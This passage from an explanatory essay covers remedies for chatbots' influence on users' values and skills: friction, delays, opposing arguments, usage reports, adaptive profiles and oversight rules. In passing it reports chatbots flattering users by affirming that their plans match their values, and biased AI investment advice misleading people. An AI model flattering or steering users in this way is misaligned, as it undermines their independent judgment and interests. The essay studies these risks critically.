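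Where people and AI have to work on the same task, as in programming, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI, like the refresher training pilots and doctors already do. They know of no evidence on whether this works for AI. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason for caution because the doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they kept working without AI on some days. Routine work on a busy day may not be good practice, particularly if nobody tells the doctor what they missed. Training on cases whose answers are known, with immediate feedback, would test the idea better and would also show whether a skill was fading.

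### Friction and opposing arguments

Values are harder to check against an independent standard. A contract's wording stays the same after a conversation, but the conversation may change the priorities the woman uses to judge the offer. Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", design features that deliberately interrupt the use of a product so that people stop and reflect. For example, the chatbot could ask the woman to rank what she cares about before discussing the offer, and show her the ranking again before she decides.

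Designers have proposed such features for privacy settings, where people often click without thinking. Buijsman and colleagues say that more research is needed on whether they help people reflect, and nobody has shown that they prevent changes in values. Interruptions alone are unlikely to be enough, since writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues had to acknowledge a disclaimer and still accepted the exaggerated text.

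A delay may be the most promising kind of friction for major decisions. If shifts in value priorities fade as quickly in real decisions as they did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, waiting a day before committing would give much of a temporary shift time to fade. A delay wouldn't help with a change that had built up over a year.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that chatbots should respond differently in "autonomy situations", in which the system is increasingly making a person's decisions or is shaping them without the person's knowledge. Possible signs are that someone hands over important choices, keeps asking for confirmation or seems to be under pressure from another person. A chatbot could add friction in these cases and otherwise not intervene. They say uniform restrictions would deprive isolated people of useful support and drive some of them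 to less regulated systems. The proposal is untested, and it requires an AI to recognise its own unnoticed influence, which may not be visible in any single reply.

Opposing arguments would give people something to compare with the chatbot's emphasis. Park and colleagues' results suggest that many people would be willing to hear them. The chatbot might have to present the other side before the user takes a position, because most of the Greenfields analysts had not stated a view when the agent gave its own. It would also have to choose which arguments count as the other side. A balanced discussion of whether the woman should take the job could cover salary, promotion, housing and the risk of regret without mentioning her parents.

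Disagreement from a chatbot may not be enough to get users to decide for themselves. In the three-week trial, people asked challenging chatbots for verdicts about as often as they asked flattering ones. Researchers haven't yet tested whether two-sided advice reduces an AI's influence on value priorities. They could test this by adding a group that receives two-sided advice to the Greenfields trial or to Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

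### Reports on one's own use

A record of past conversations does not depend on what the user now remembers or values, and it can surprise them, as it did many of the people who donated their chat histories.

The donors' results counted only what they had asked for. To notice a change in their values, people would also need to see what the chatbot had contributed. A report might show the woman that the chatbot brought up promotion before she did in 40 of 50 conversations about work, but brought up her parents first in only two. She could ask whether she would still want her ambition knowing that history, as Christman's test requires. The numbers wouldn't prove that the chatbot had caused her ambition, and she might conclude that she had simply been glad of the advice.

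The company that makes the chatbot would most likely produce the report, using another AI to sort the messages. If that AI made errors, or the company chose flattering categories, this would affect the standard that the user relies on. An outside service could analyse a downloaded history more independently, but this would expose very private conversations. No study has yet tested whether such reports help people correct changes that they would reject.

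### AI that adapts to the user's values

Developers could make an AI adapt to its users' values instead of asking users to resist the AI's. Buijsman and colleagues recommend this alongside friction, because a user whose values differ greatly from the system's would otherwise have to examine every small influence. Adaptation would matter most for people whose values current models represent poorly, including many outside Western countries. For example, a user who puts family duty first would not have to keep correcting advice that treats independence as the default.

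One objection is that the system might entrench whatever the user valued when it built their profile. If the chatbot never updated the priorities it recorded for the woman in January, it would keep steering her towards jobs near her parents even after she had led a project and found that she loved it. Regular updates create the opposite problem, because by December her priorities partly reflect what the chatbot has emphasised. A profile based on her recent messages would treat the effects of that emphasis as her own wishes and reinforce them.

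Another objection is that adaptation can turn into flattery. A chatbot that knows what a user values can easily tell them that their plan expresses those values. In Maier and colleagues' donation study, ChatGPT usually did this without any special effort to adapt. Park and colleagues' distinction suggests a better design, in which the AI starts from the user's values but can still recommend against their plan. The ability to adapt to a user's values would also make a manipulative system more persuasive, and Buijsman and colleagues warn that personalisation harms privacy and can introduce bias.

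Users could limit some of these risks if they could read and edit the profile, see when it had changed and switch it off. The woman might then notice in June that "wants to live near parents" had moved down the list. No one has yet tested whether adaptive systems protect authenticity. Researchers would have to compare them with ordinary chatbots over months and count both the unwanted changes the adaptive systems prevented and the welcome ones they held back.

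### Rules for overseers and developers

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) summarises Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring that humans be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, in order to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the article, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

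The article therefore covers people's ability to interpret and override an AI system's output, but doesn't generally require an independent standard to compare the output with. A formal power to override does little good if using it endangers someone's career, as the doctors who use NarxCare have reason to fear. The rule applies to designated high-risk uses, such as hiring, so it normally wouldn't cover a general chatbot that discusses a job offer with the woman.

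For such chatbots, developers' own guidelines matter more. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that the model should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard resembles the philosophers' tests and has the same problem when the reliance has shaped the reflection. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. But a model with no agenda could follow this rule and still change what its users care about, for example by habitually mentioning salary first.

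Regulators could instead check how advice affects people. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports an experiment by Joshua Greubel, Henrik Guhling and Fabian Herweg in which some investments were clearly worse than an available alternative. Biased AI recommendations misled even people who would otherwise have chosen very well. Herweg argues that telling customers about the AI is not enough, and that providers should have to align its advice with customers' interests and submit to monitoring and audits. An auditor can check investment advice by counting how often customers end up with the worse product. The woman's decision involves no such product, so an auditor would have to vary what the chatbot emphasises and measure whether users' priorities change to match.
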